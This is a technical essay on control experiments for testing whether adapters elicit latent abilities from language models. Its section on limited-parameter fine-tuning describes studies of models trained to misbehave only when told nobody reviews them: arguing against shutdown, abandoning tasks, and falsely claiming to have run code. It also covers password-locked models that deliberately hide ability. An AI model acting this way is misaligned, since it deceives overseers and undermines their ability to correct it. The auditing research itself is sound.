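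The difference, which is the information in the model, is at most C(T_δ), because C(T_δ | θ) can't be negative. C(T_δ) is at most the length of any program that works without pretraining. Suppose an adapter with 73,728 16-bit weights brings a random base to 80% accuracy. The adapter, a little code and a random seed make up a program of about 1.2 million bits, so no pretrained model can contain much more information than that about doing the task at 80% accuracy.

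A failed random arm provides no such limit. The only program guaranteed to reach 67.6% on GSM8K contains Olmo3-7B itself, whose 7 billion weights take up about 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. The experiment therefore does not show whether pretraining supplied a few thousand bits of information about school mathematics or billions.

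## What else besides a random network should be compared?

A random network lacks the tested ability, but it also lacks English, arithmetic and everything else that a model learns from text. Outperforming it shows that pretraining helped, but not that the behavior was latent. Moment-matched weights and longer searches make the random control fairer, but they don't fix this problem, because the network still has no pretraining. For example, pretraining made the invented rule about restaurant reviews much easier to learn, although neither the pretrained nor the random network had the rule beforehand.

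It is best to keep the random network and add comparisons that remove less of what the model learned in pretraining. A researcher can train the same adapter on a base whose pretraining left out the relevant data, train it on a related model that doesn't show the behavior, or teach the tested model an unrelated behavior. In these negative controls, the researcher has reason to think the ability or behavior is absent. A positive control, which is a model in which someone has deliberately hidden the ability, shows whether the test can find an ability that is there.

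### Bases pretrained without the relevant data

The cleanest negative control is a data-filtered base model, which has the same architecture and nearly the same pretraining but was not trained on text about the topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed documents related to dual-use biology from the training data of some models and kept them for a baseline. Every model was trained on 550 billion tokens, and filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

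O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data to make openly released models harder to misuse. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering evidently removed knowledge without removing the general skills needed to apply it. A random-network control can't separate that knowledge from those skills, but anyone can train the same adapter on the filtered and unfiltered models, which were released partly so that others could study the effects of removing data.

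A gap between those versions can't come from general English or familiarity with multiple-choice questions, but it can come from knowledge of neighboring topics, because the filters were deliberately broad. The stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase. The weaker filter used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Comparing adapters on the two filtered base models would give some idea of how much the extra removal matters.

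Filters can also miss relevant documents, and the gap then understates what the topic's data contributed. Cost is a larger obstacle, because each new topic needs a new pretraining run and few researchers can afford one at this size.

### Relearning speed in models that behave alike

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used much smaller models, so they could pretrain both versions themselves.

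| | Language experiment | Arithmetic experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
| Full model's training data | English and Korean | English and all four operations |
| Filtered model's training data | English | English, addition and subtraction |
| Later fine-tuning data | About 8 million tokens of Korean | About 2 million tokens, a quarter of the mix being multiplication and division |

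They then trained two more models to imitate the filtered model's output probabilities. One started from the full model and the other from random weights. Both matched the filtered model almost perfectly, even on Korean or on multiplication and division.

Finally, they fine-tuned the filtered model and its two imitators on the missing material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and plotting the best result at each step. The imitator that started from the full model relearned much faster than the filtered model, while the one that started from random weights relearned at close to the filtered model's speed. The imitator that started from the full model was ahead at every learning rate, so the tuning problems that affect many random-initialization controls don't explain this result.

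All three models behaved alike before fine-tuning, so starting behavior can't explain the difference in learning speed. Imitation training can't explain it either, because both imitators were trained that way. The remaining difference is what pretraining left in the full model's weights. This is some of the best evidence that learning speed can reveal an ability that a model's behavior doesn't show.

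The final score after fine-tuning is much less informative. In a comment on the forum post *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, a team member reported that even the filtered arithmetic model, which had never trained on multiplication or division, reached 50% under the strongest fine-tuning. Without that model as a control, an evaluator could easily have mistaken a rise to 50% for the return of hidden knowledge.

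These experiments are an unusually favorable case. Korean made up half of the full language model's data, whereas a real model may have learned an ability from a tiny share of its data. The filtered language model also trained on only half as many tokens, although the arithmetic experiment avoided this by substituting more English. Lee, Foote and colleagues don't describe using adapters, so the speed differences might not be the same with an adapter.

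Their work also suggests a cheaper way to make a negative control. The researcher first suppresses the ability with an unlearning method, which fine-tunes a model to stop showing it. One such method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. Suppression alone leaves the ability easy to recover, so the next step damages all of the weights:

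θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, and α and β control the damage. Setting both to 1 gives a random network. The damaged model then trains to imitate the suppressed one until its other abilities return. More damage made relearning slower but repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method matched the filtered model's resistance to relearning with 60 to 80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

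Repair may be incomplete in a larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, the method lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 4.88 points on average, so an adapter could do worse on the repaired base only because that base is weaker.

### Training only part of an adapter

A researcher who can't make a filtered base can use existing models and control behaviors as comparisons. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looking for tendencies rather than abilities. For instance, a model might be able to flatter its users but do so only in situations an auditor never thinks to test.

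Their method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, trains a randomly chosen fraction p of the available parameters on blatant examples of the behavior. Training usually lasts 100 steps. Another language model then scores answers to held-out prompts, typically from 0 to 100, for how strongly they show the behavior. If e(p) is the score after training a fraction p, the recovered elicitability is

R(p) = e(p) / e(1)

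If training 5% of the parameters gives a score of 32 and training all of them gives 50, R is 0.64. Kane and colleagues expected R to be higher when the model already had the hidden behavior.

They first built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers, and the other behaved well regardless. The hidden behaviors were:

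- validating flawed reasoning
- ignoring risks in the user's request
- stopping partway through a task
- arguing against being shut down
- recommending a tempting but worse option

Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the models with hidden behaviors from their controls. After training 5% of the parameters on 450 examples, the model with the hidden behavior showed it more strongly than the control in all five pairs. The difference was largest when 3 to 10% of the parameters were trainable for most behaviors, and 10 to 50% for unfinished tasks.

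The separation disappeared when there were too few trainable parameters for either model to learn anything, or enough for both to learn the behavior. As with pretrained and random bases, testing only one badly chosen size could have missed the difference.

These fractions can still amount to many weights. A rank-32 version of the earlier million-weight adapter has 33.6 million weights, so 5% is about 1.7 million. Kane and colleagues give their fractions as 3 to 25% of LoRA parameters, but describe some of the Qwen3-8B runs as using a percentage of total parameters, which would be far more weights. Either way, the evidence comes from the difference between models, not from the adapter being too small to hold the behavior.

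The pairs also had a confound, because the models with hidden behaviors had trained on about 7,200 examples and the controls on about 3,600. But a second experiment makes this an unlikely explanation. Kane and colleagues trained each of the five misbehaving models on all five behaviors. With 5% of parameters trainable, four of the five recovered nearly all of the full effect for their own behavior but not for the others. The fifth, which left tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own hidden behavior, which is a false negative because the researchers knew the behavior was there.

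The training examples don't have to match the hidden behavior exactly. Kane and colleagues also tested seven models from AuditBench, a suite of Qwen3-14B models that other researchers had given various hidden behaviors. For a model skeptical of AI legislation, they used 200 training examples that were dismissive of internal safety reviews. All seven models could be distinguished from ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10 to 20% of LoRA parameters were trainable.

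These seven models, out of thirteen, passed a preregistered screening. Each had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. The screening makes the test cleaner but excludes weak or subtle behaviors, which an auditor is most likely to miss. Even without the screening, seven successes in seven independent trials would be compatible with a miss rate of about 35%.

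### Natural behaviors and control behaviors

Deliberately planted behaviors may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Kane and colleagues therefore tested Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express apparent emotional distress after several turns of conversation. Their controls were Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, which don't. Training 15 to 25% of the LoRA parameters was enough for Gemma to express as much distress as it did after full adapter training. The other two models did not reach their own full-training levels when 25% or less of the parameters were trained.

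The three models differ in architecture, pretraining data and post-training, and any of these could affect how quickly an adapter teaches a new style. Training control behaviors into the same model avoids this problem. Kane and colleagues trained Gemma to answer English questions in Greek and, separately, to mention birds in almost every sentence. With 5% of LoRA parameters trainable, R was 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both control behaviors.

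This R of 0.89 needs some care, because Gemma's distress score was already 15 before training. It rose to 35 with 5% of the parameters trainable and to 39 with all of them. The untrained model would therefore have an R of 15/39, or 0.38. Measured as a share of the gain, as in the performance gap recovered, the result at 5% is

(35 − 15) / (39 − 15) = 0.83

The denominator is unstable too. Full adapter training peaked at 61 after 20 steps, then fell to 39, and 35 is only 57% of that peak. The 95% confidence interval for R is also wide, from 0.60 to 1.27. The smallest sufficient fraction was 15% in one Gemma comparison and 5% in the other, so it's better to rely on the contrast between behaviors than on an exact threshold.

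The results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B avoid the problem with the starting score because all three behaviors tested scored at most 1 out of 100 before training. An automated search by the research organization Transluce had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code when it had not. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out at users, after about a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs, after about 920,000. Kane and colleagues trained the model on 500 examples of each behavior.

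| Behavior | R with 5% of LoRA parameters trainable | When the control behavior first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have run code | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.78) | |
| Lashing out | 0.00 | At 10%, with R = 0.24 |
| Recommending hard drugs | 0.00 | At 15%, with R = 0.11 |

The method agreed with an independent search, which is stronger evidence than agreement with a behavior the researchers planted. But safety training probably works against both control behaviors, which may make them harder to teach. Different models also wrote the examples, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the false claims about code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the examples for the other two behaviors. A better-matched control would be another mild form of dishonesty that the model doesn't normally show, with examples from the same writer.

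Running the control behaviors on the comparison models would also help. If Qwen3-32B and OLMo also learned distress more easily than Greek answers, some of the contrast in Gemma would come from the tasks themselves. The five-by-five experiment with Qwen3-8B controlled for this, because each behavior was the target for one model and a control for the other four.

The Greek result also shows why this method can't simply take over as a test of latent ability. Gemma can presumably write Greek when asked, yet 5% of the parameters weren't enough to make it answer English questions in Greek. Because R can be low when a model has an ability but no tendency to use it, a low R is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

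Kane and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. They tested few candidate behaviors, and they haven't established its false positive or false negative rates or compared it with other auditing methods in a realistic setting. An auditor has to suspect a behavior before writing examples of it, and nobody yet knows how closely those examples must resemble the actual behavior. Even a successful test doesn't identify the situations that trigger the behavior.

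### Models with a known hidden ability

A failed elicitation test could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the test is too weak. To tell these apart, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced a positive control in 2024. A password-locked model performs well when its prompt contains a password and imitates a much weaker model otherwise. To make one, the researcher trains the model on two kinds of examples:

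- prompts with the password, paired with strong answers
- prompts without it, paired with the weaker model's answers

The researcher then fine-tunes the locked model without using the password. Since the password still brings out the strong answers, the researcher can measure the result against a known ceiling.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems step by step, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred demonstrations. One likely reason is that a full solution contains far more information than a choice among four answers, which carries at most 2 bits. Researchers should therefore calibrate with the same answer format as the real test, because the number of demonstrations a coding task needs doesn't show how many a yes/no task needs.

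Some tests did not recover the full ability even though the model certainly had it. The locked model never explained errors in code as accurately as it did with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate the demonstrations well. Training on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised performance above Llama's own but left it below the ceiling, no matter how many demonstrations were used. Researchers with mediocre training labels could easily conclude that an ability is missing when the labels are the problem.

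Ordinary password-locked models may also be too easy to unlock. The model has recently practiced the task, and fine-tuning may only need to undo a shallow habit of answering badly. Hofstätter and colleagues made harder positive controls with circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations. Prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but on code generation only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken ones. Using both kinds gives a better idea of a test's sensitivity, though a natural latent ability could be harder to recover than one hidden by either method.

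For an adapter study, the researcher can lock a copy of the tested model so that it hides its ability on a comparable task, then train the same adapter on it with the same search. If the adapter can't recover an ability the copy is known to have, its failure on the tested model is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

### Training on something else

All of these controls leave open the possibility that the fine-tuning examples taught some of the ability. Leaving the tested material out of those examples makes this less likely. In the password-locked experiments, demonstrations from one easily recognizable group of problems also unlocked good performance on the other groups. Fine-tuning could even unlock abilities hidden behind a different password.

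Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found an extreme case in image classifiers that had supposedly forgotten particular training images. Accuracy on those images was around 50% after unlearning, but it could recover to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on only the images the classifier was meant to remember.

A classifier can recognize images it has never seen, so recovery alone doesn't prove that it had kept information about the images it was made to forget. The essential comparison is with a classifier retrained from scratch without those images. For a language model, the equivalent is a base model pretrained without the relevant data. If training on algebra improves that model's performance on geometry as much as the tested model's, the improvement is probably ordinary generalization.

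### What a gap at each step shows

The bases below run from the one that lacks the most to the one that lacks nothing.

| Comparison base | What it lacks | What it means if the tested model learns faster |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Everything learned in training | Pretraining helped in some way |
| Data-filtered base | Whatever only the removed documents taught | Those documents helped, beyond general language skills |
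| Related model without the behavior | The behavior, plus unknown differences in data and training | The behavior may be latent, but other differences could explain the gap |
| Paired copy trained without the behavior | Only the training that produced the behavior | That training left something in the weights that makes the behavior easier to learn |
| Password-locked copy | Nothing except the default display of the ability | The lock is harder to undo than whatever limits the tested model |

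A related model from another developer may belong higher or lower in this order, since nobody knows exactly how its training differed. Control behaviors are not in the table because they change the training examples but keep the same base. They help show whether the tested model simply learns everything quickly.

With several bases, the researcher can split the sample-efficiency gap into parts. Suppose that two invented tasks need these numbers of examples to reach the same accuracy:

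| Task | Random | Data-filtered | Tested model | Password-locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up restaurant rule | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Ability partly or fully learned in pretraining | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 80 |

The random network and the tested model differ by a factor of 100 on both tasks. For the restaurant rule, general pretraining accounts for the whole gap (100 × 1), because no document stated the rule and so filtering changed nothing. The tested model also needs 20 times as many examples as a copy that knows the rule but hides it, so the adapter is probably teaching the rule.

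For the second task, general pretraining accounts for a factor of 5 in the gap and the removed documents for a factor of 20. The tested model needs only slightly more examples than the locked copy, as expected if the ability were latent. But the documents might have supplied only specialized vocabulary that makes the ability very easy to teach. A control task that uses the same vocabulary but requires a new skill would test this. If the tested model also learned that skill from about 100 examples, its fast learning on the original task would no longer be good evidence that it already had the ability.

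## How does a full study fit together, and what may it conclude?

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a rank-1 adapter elicits a yes/no classification skill X from model M. Before any training, the researcher has to turn the design rules into a list of runs and decide which results would count against the claim.

### The plan

| Decision | Choice in the example |
|---|---|
| Bases | M, and moment-matched random copies of it, with a new copy for every repeat |
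| Adapter budgets | 1% and 10% of a rank-1 adapter's weights, then ranks 1, 8 and 64 |
| Training examples | 20, 100, 500, 2,500, 12,500 and 62,500 |
| Learning rates | Seven from 0.00001 to 0.01, with more if the best is at either end |
| Target | 80% accuracy on held-out examples, with 70% as a second target |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the best validation score hasn't improved in the second half of a run, or after ten times the steps M needed |
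| Main result | Ratio of the numbers of examples that the two bases need at rank 1 |

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, used a written plan of this kind to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. They froze each analysis plan with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them. They decided in advance to call the two methods equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lay within 2 points of zero.

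Alderete and colleagues also fixed the learning rates in their plan. On their main test, with 15 seeds per method, full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points, with an interval from 1.17 to 2.95, so the test was inconclusive. In a later search, both methods did best at a quarter of the planned rate, and the planned rate turned out to have hurt LoRA's performance far more. At the new rates, LoRA led by 0.37 points and the methods counted as equivalent. Alderete and colleagues kept the original test as the primary one and reported the second as a follow-up. A plan for a random-initialization control should therefore fix the procedure for choosing the learning rate rather than the rate itself.

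The target should come from the pretrained arm alone. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes a cautious procedure. After a large search, it repeats the winning setting and takes the worst test error among the ten repeats that met the validation target. M itself might usually miss a target based on its single best run.

### What it costs

The full grid has 2 bases, 5 budgets, 6 dataset sizes, 7 learning rates and 3 seeds:

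2 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 3 = 1,260 runs

Six-sevenths of these runs use a learning rate that isn't the best one. It takes fewer runs to tune with one seed (420 runs) and then repeat only the winning settings with five fresh seeds (300 runs). The total is 720 runs, and each reported result uses five seeds instead of three.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured what this shortcut saves. Getting 100 results with a new search for each took 1,070 hours, while one search followed by 100 repeats took 21. The drawback is that all the repeats share the luck of one search. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, then k repeats are worth only

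k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, five repeats are worth 2.8 and a hundred are worth 4.8. Repeats that changed only the initial weights were never worth more than about two independent results. Changing everything except the search raised that to between 2 and 100, depending on the task, at no extra cost.

The 720 runs cover only M and one kind of random base. A fresh-draw base at rank 1 adds 72 runs, and a positive and a negative control at rank 1 add 144. Training all the weights of both bases on the largest dataset, to help interpret a failure, adds 24 and brings the total to 960.

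When compute is short, the budgets should go first, because the claim concerns a rank-1 adapter. The dataset sizes can go next.

| Version of the two-base study | Runs |
|---|---|
| Five budgets, six dataset sizes | 720 |
| Three budgets, six dataset sizes | 432 |
| Three budgets, four dataset sizes | 288 |
| Rank 1 only, four dataset sizes | 96 |

Counting runs understates the largest dataset's share of the compute. One pass over all six datasets covers 78,120 examples, and 80% of them are in the largest. For that dataset, the researcher could try three learning rates around the best one from the next-largest dataset, which would cut its tuning runs from 70 to 30.

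Alderete and colleagues saved more runs by treating smaller datasets as checkpoints of a single run. In the example, that would reduce 720 runs to 120. But each checkpoint has been trained on its examples only once, and an adapter usually needs many passes over 20 examples to learn anything from them, so checkpoints are suitable for a pilot but a poor basis for the final ratio.

The random arm needs its full learning rate search, its long step limit, and several random bases. Cutting the search from seven rates to four would save only 180 of the 720 runs and could bring back the untuned control that the design is meant to avoid.

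### Which seeds to vary

The random base's weights, the adapter's initial weights, and the choice and order of training examples all vary by chance, so each needs its own seed. Many training scripts set a single seed and draw every random number from the same stream. *TALAN* (2026) points out that this makes comparisons uneven when one method uses more random numbers than the other. Generating a random base can use billions of them before the adapter is initialized, so "seed 1" would give the two arms different initial adapter weights. With separate seeds, both arms can use the same initial adapter weights and the same training examples, which removes some of the noise.

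The training sets should also be nested, so that the 500-example set includes the 100-example set. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows how a learning curve can mislead. With one seed, an adapter seemed to improve steadily as its training set grew, by 14 test items out of 1,000. But the averages over three new seeds, with nested training sets, differed by only one item across the four sizes.

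Small adapters may need more seeds than large ones. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) tested LoRA on a 60-million-parameter model that writes database queries, and found a standard deviation across three seeds of 6.3 points at rank 2 and 1.3 at rank 32. Those figures are rough because spread is hard to estimate from three runs. If three scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2 to 25, assuming a normal distribution.

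The formula that Alderete and colleagues used gives the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of seeds per arm:

2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

If σ is 4 points, that is 7.1 points with five seeds and 4.1 with fifteen. Five seeds are enough to detect the large gaps these controls often produce, but not to show that two bases are nearly equal.

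### One pretrained base, many random ones

A researcher can easily generate random bases but usually has only one M. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that made it. The claim "A rank-1 adapter elicits X from M" is about one model, so the researcher may treat M as fixed and repeat only the adapter training. The result doesn't show how another model from the same recipe would behave.

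That restriction can matter a lot. Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their seeds. Every copy was about 63% accurate on a test of pronoun interpretation, but the correlation between a copy's errors and the gender balance of occupations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

If the random control has five runs, each should use a different random base. Suppose the choice of base and the adapter seed each contribute a standard deviation of 3 points. The average of five adapters on one random base then has a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 1.9 for one adapter on each of five bases. A researcher who runs several adapters per base should average their results and treat each base as one observation.

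The choice of test examples adds uncertainty, as the choice of seeds does. Sellam and colleagues account for both by repeatedly resampling the seeds and the test examples and recalculating the difference each time. In one of their comparisons, resampling only the seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, and resampling only the test examples gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the difference that looked convincing when only the seeds were resampled could easily have been noise.

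*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is unusually well suited to testing claims about pretraining in general. It extends the Pythia language models to ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and includes checkpoints from step 0, before any training. A researcher could therefore train the same adapter on ten pretrained models and on the exact random network from which each one started. Those random networks are fresh draws, so the researcher would still need moment-matched copies. The models are also small by current standards.

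### When some seeds succeed and others fail

Averages work well when scores cluster around one value. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2026) trained 80 to 250 copies of various models and found that the scores often formed two clusters. In one experiment, they randomized the final attention layer and output head of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, then trained the whole model on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some seeds stayed near 0% because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others scored at least 25%, the guessing rate. With more than 20% MMLU, every seed scored about 25% or higher.

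Here the clusters appeared in the loss as well as in exact-match scores, which can create clusters artificially. Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to turn statements into questions and tested whether they had learned the correct grammatical rule. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore come from runs that mostly score near 70% or from runs that score either 100% or 0%.

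The same thing happens in ordinary pretraining. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten Pythia runs at each size on short prompts, such as one where the model must finish repeating a string. At the smaller sizes, some runs never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten did, though at different points in training. The tests were simple and each used a single prompt, but they suggest that M might have an ability that a twin with another seed would lack.

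Random bases could split in the same way. Suppose that the adapter reaches 90% on three random bases out of ten and stays at 50%, the guessing rate, on the rest. Its true average is 62%. If M always reaches 90%, a study with three seeds would report one of these results:

| Random runs that succeed | Chance of this result | Average random score | Reported gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 34% | 50% | 40 |
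| 1 of 3 | 44% | 63% | 27 |
| 2 of 3 | 19% | 77% | 13 |
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 90% | 0 |

About a third of such studies would have no successes, which might lead researchers to conclude that the adapter can't learn X without pretraining. With five seeds, 17% of studies would still have no successes. Five failures out of five are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, and ten failures out of ten with a rate as high as 26%.

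One random base is enough to refute premise 2, that an adapter so small could not hold the ability, if the adapter trained on that base scores well on new test data. The average is therefore the wrong statistic for this premise. For the sample-efficiency gap, the researcher should report the share of runs that succeed separately from the average score of those runs, and plot every run.

Clusters also make tuning with one seed risky. A good learning rate might fail on that seed and lose to a worse rate. Using three tuning seeds for the random arm at rank 1 would add 84 runs. If some of the five repeats then succeed and others fail, the researcher should add more seeds to both arms, up to a limit set in the plan.

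Failed runs belong in the results, because a researcher who dropped failed random-initialization runs after seeing the gap could get almost any answer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight language models trained identically except for their seeds, three of which failed to converge. It separates out the failures by model quality alone, before calculating any of the measures it studies, and still shows them.

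### An interval for the ratio

Each repeat covers all six dataset sizes, so it produces a complete learning curve. Interpolating between the sizes gives the number of examples at which that curve crosses 80%. Suppose that the five repeats give:

| Base | Examples needed in each repeat | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| M | 80, 90, 100, 120, 140 | 104 |
| Random | 4,000, 7,000, 10,000, 15,000, 24,000 | 10,016 |

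A geometric mean, which takes logarithms before averaging, is best. Otherwise the slowest run dominates, and an interval for the ratio can extend below zero. On a log scale, needing twice as many examples and needing half as many are equally far from no difference.

In base-10 logarithms, the averages are 2.017 and 4.001, a difference of 1.984 with a standard error of 0.141. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends about 2.6 standard errors each way, from 1.619 to 2.350. Converted back, the ratio is 96, with an interval from 42 to 224. "About 100 times" would be a fair summary, but "96 times" alone would suggest much more precision than five seeds provide.

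Now suppose that the largest dataset had only 12,500 examples. The two slowest random runs would be censored, and the estimate would depend on how the researcher treated them:

| Treatment of the two unfinished runs | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 63 |
| Count them as 12,500 | 82 |
| Use their true values, which the researcher wouldn't know | 96 |

Both shortcuts make pretraining look less useful than it was. The ratio of the medians is 100 either way, because the middle random run still finishes. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) compares both shortcuts with imputation, which fills in plausible values above the limit. But imputation assumes every run would eventually finish, and a rank-1 adapter on a random base might never reach the target.

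Plotting the share of runs that have reached the target by each dataset size avoids this assumption. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes a competition between training methods that was scored with similar curves. If a method fails some tasks, its curve levels off below 100%. If most random runs fail, the researcher should report the share that failed and a lower bound on the median ratio, and leave out the interval.

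### What each outcome permits

| Result at rank 1 | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Both bases reach the target with similar amounts of data | The adapter can learn X from these examples without pretraining, so its small size is no evidence that M already had X |
| Only M reaches the target | Within the settings, seeds and limits tested, the adapter needed something from pretraining |
| Both reach it, but M needs far fewer examples | Pretraining reduced the data needed by a factor of about 96 (42 to 224) at this target |
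| Neither reaches it | This adapter and these examples did not produce X in M |
| The result changes with the choice of random base | Part of the gap comes from whatever distinguishes the random bases |

A study should call two amounts of data similar only if the interval for their ratio lies inside a margin set in advance, such as one-half to two. A statistically insignificant difference isn't enough, since a study with few seeds will find most differences insignificant.

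None of these results is enough to claim that the adapter elicits X. Even if only M succeeds, or M succeeds far sooner, the claim still needs the other controls. M should learn X much faster than a comparable base that lacks X, and about as fast as a password-locked copy, which has X but shows it only when given the password.

If both bases succeed but M needs far less data, the argument from adapter size fails, because a rank-1 adapter can evidently hold X. The researcher can still argue from the small number of labels M needed.

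When neither base succeeds, the failure is evidence that M lacked X only if the same search unlocks X in the locked copy.

A result that depends on which kind of random base is used needs more care, because the researcher could choose whichever base supports the claim. Suppose the adapter fails on every fresh draw but reaches 80% on moment-matched bases. Moment matching copies too little from M to include X, so premise 2 fails, and the failure on fresh draws probably came from badly scaled weights.

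If the adapter succeeds only on spectrum-matched bases, the program also includes the singular values, which take up half as much space as a rank-1 adapter on a square matrix. If it succeeds only when the random base keeps M's token embeddings, the claim should be about the embeddings. The researcher should report results for every planned random base and draw the conclusion about premise 2 from the base on which the adapter did best.
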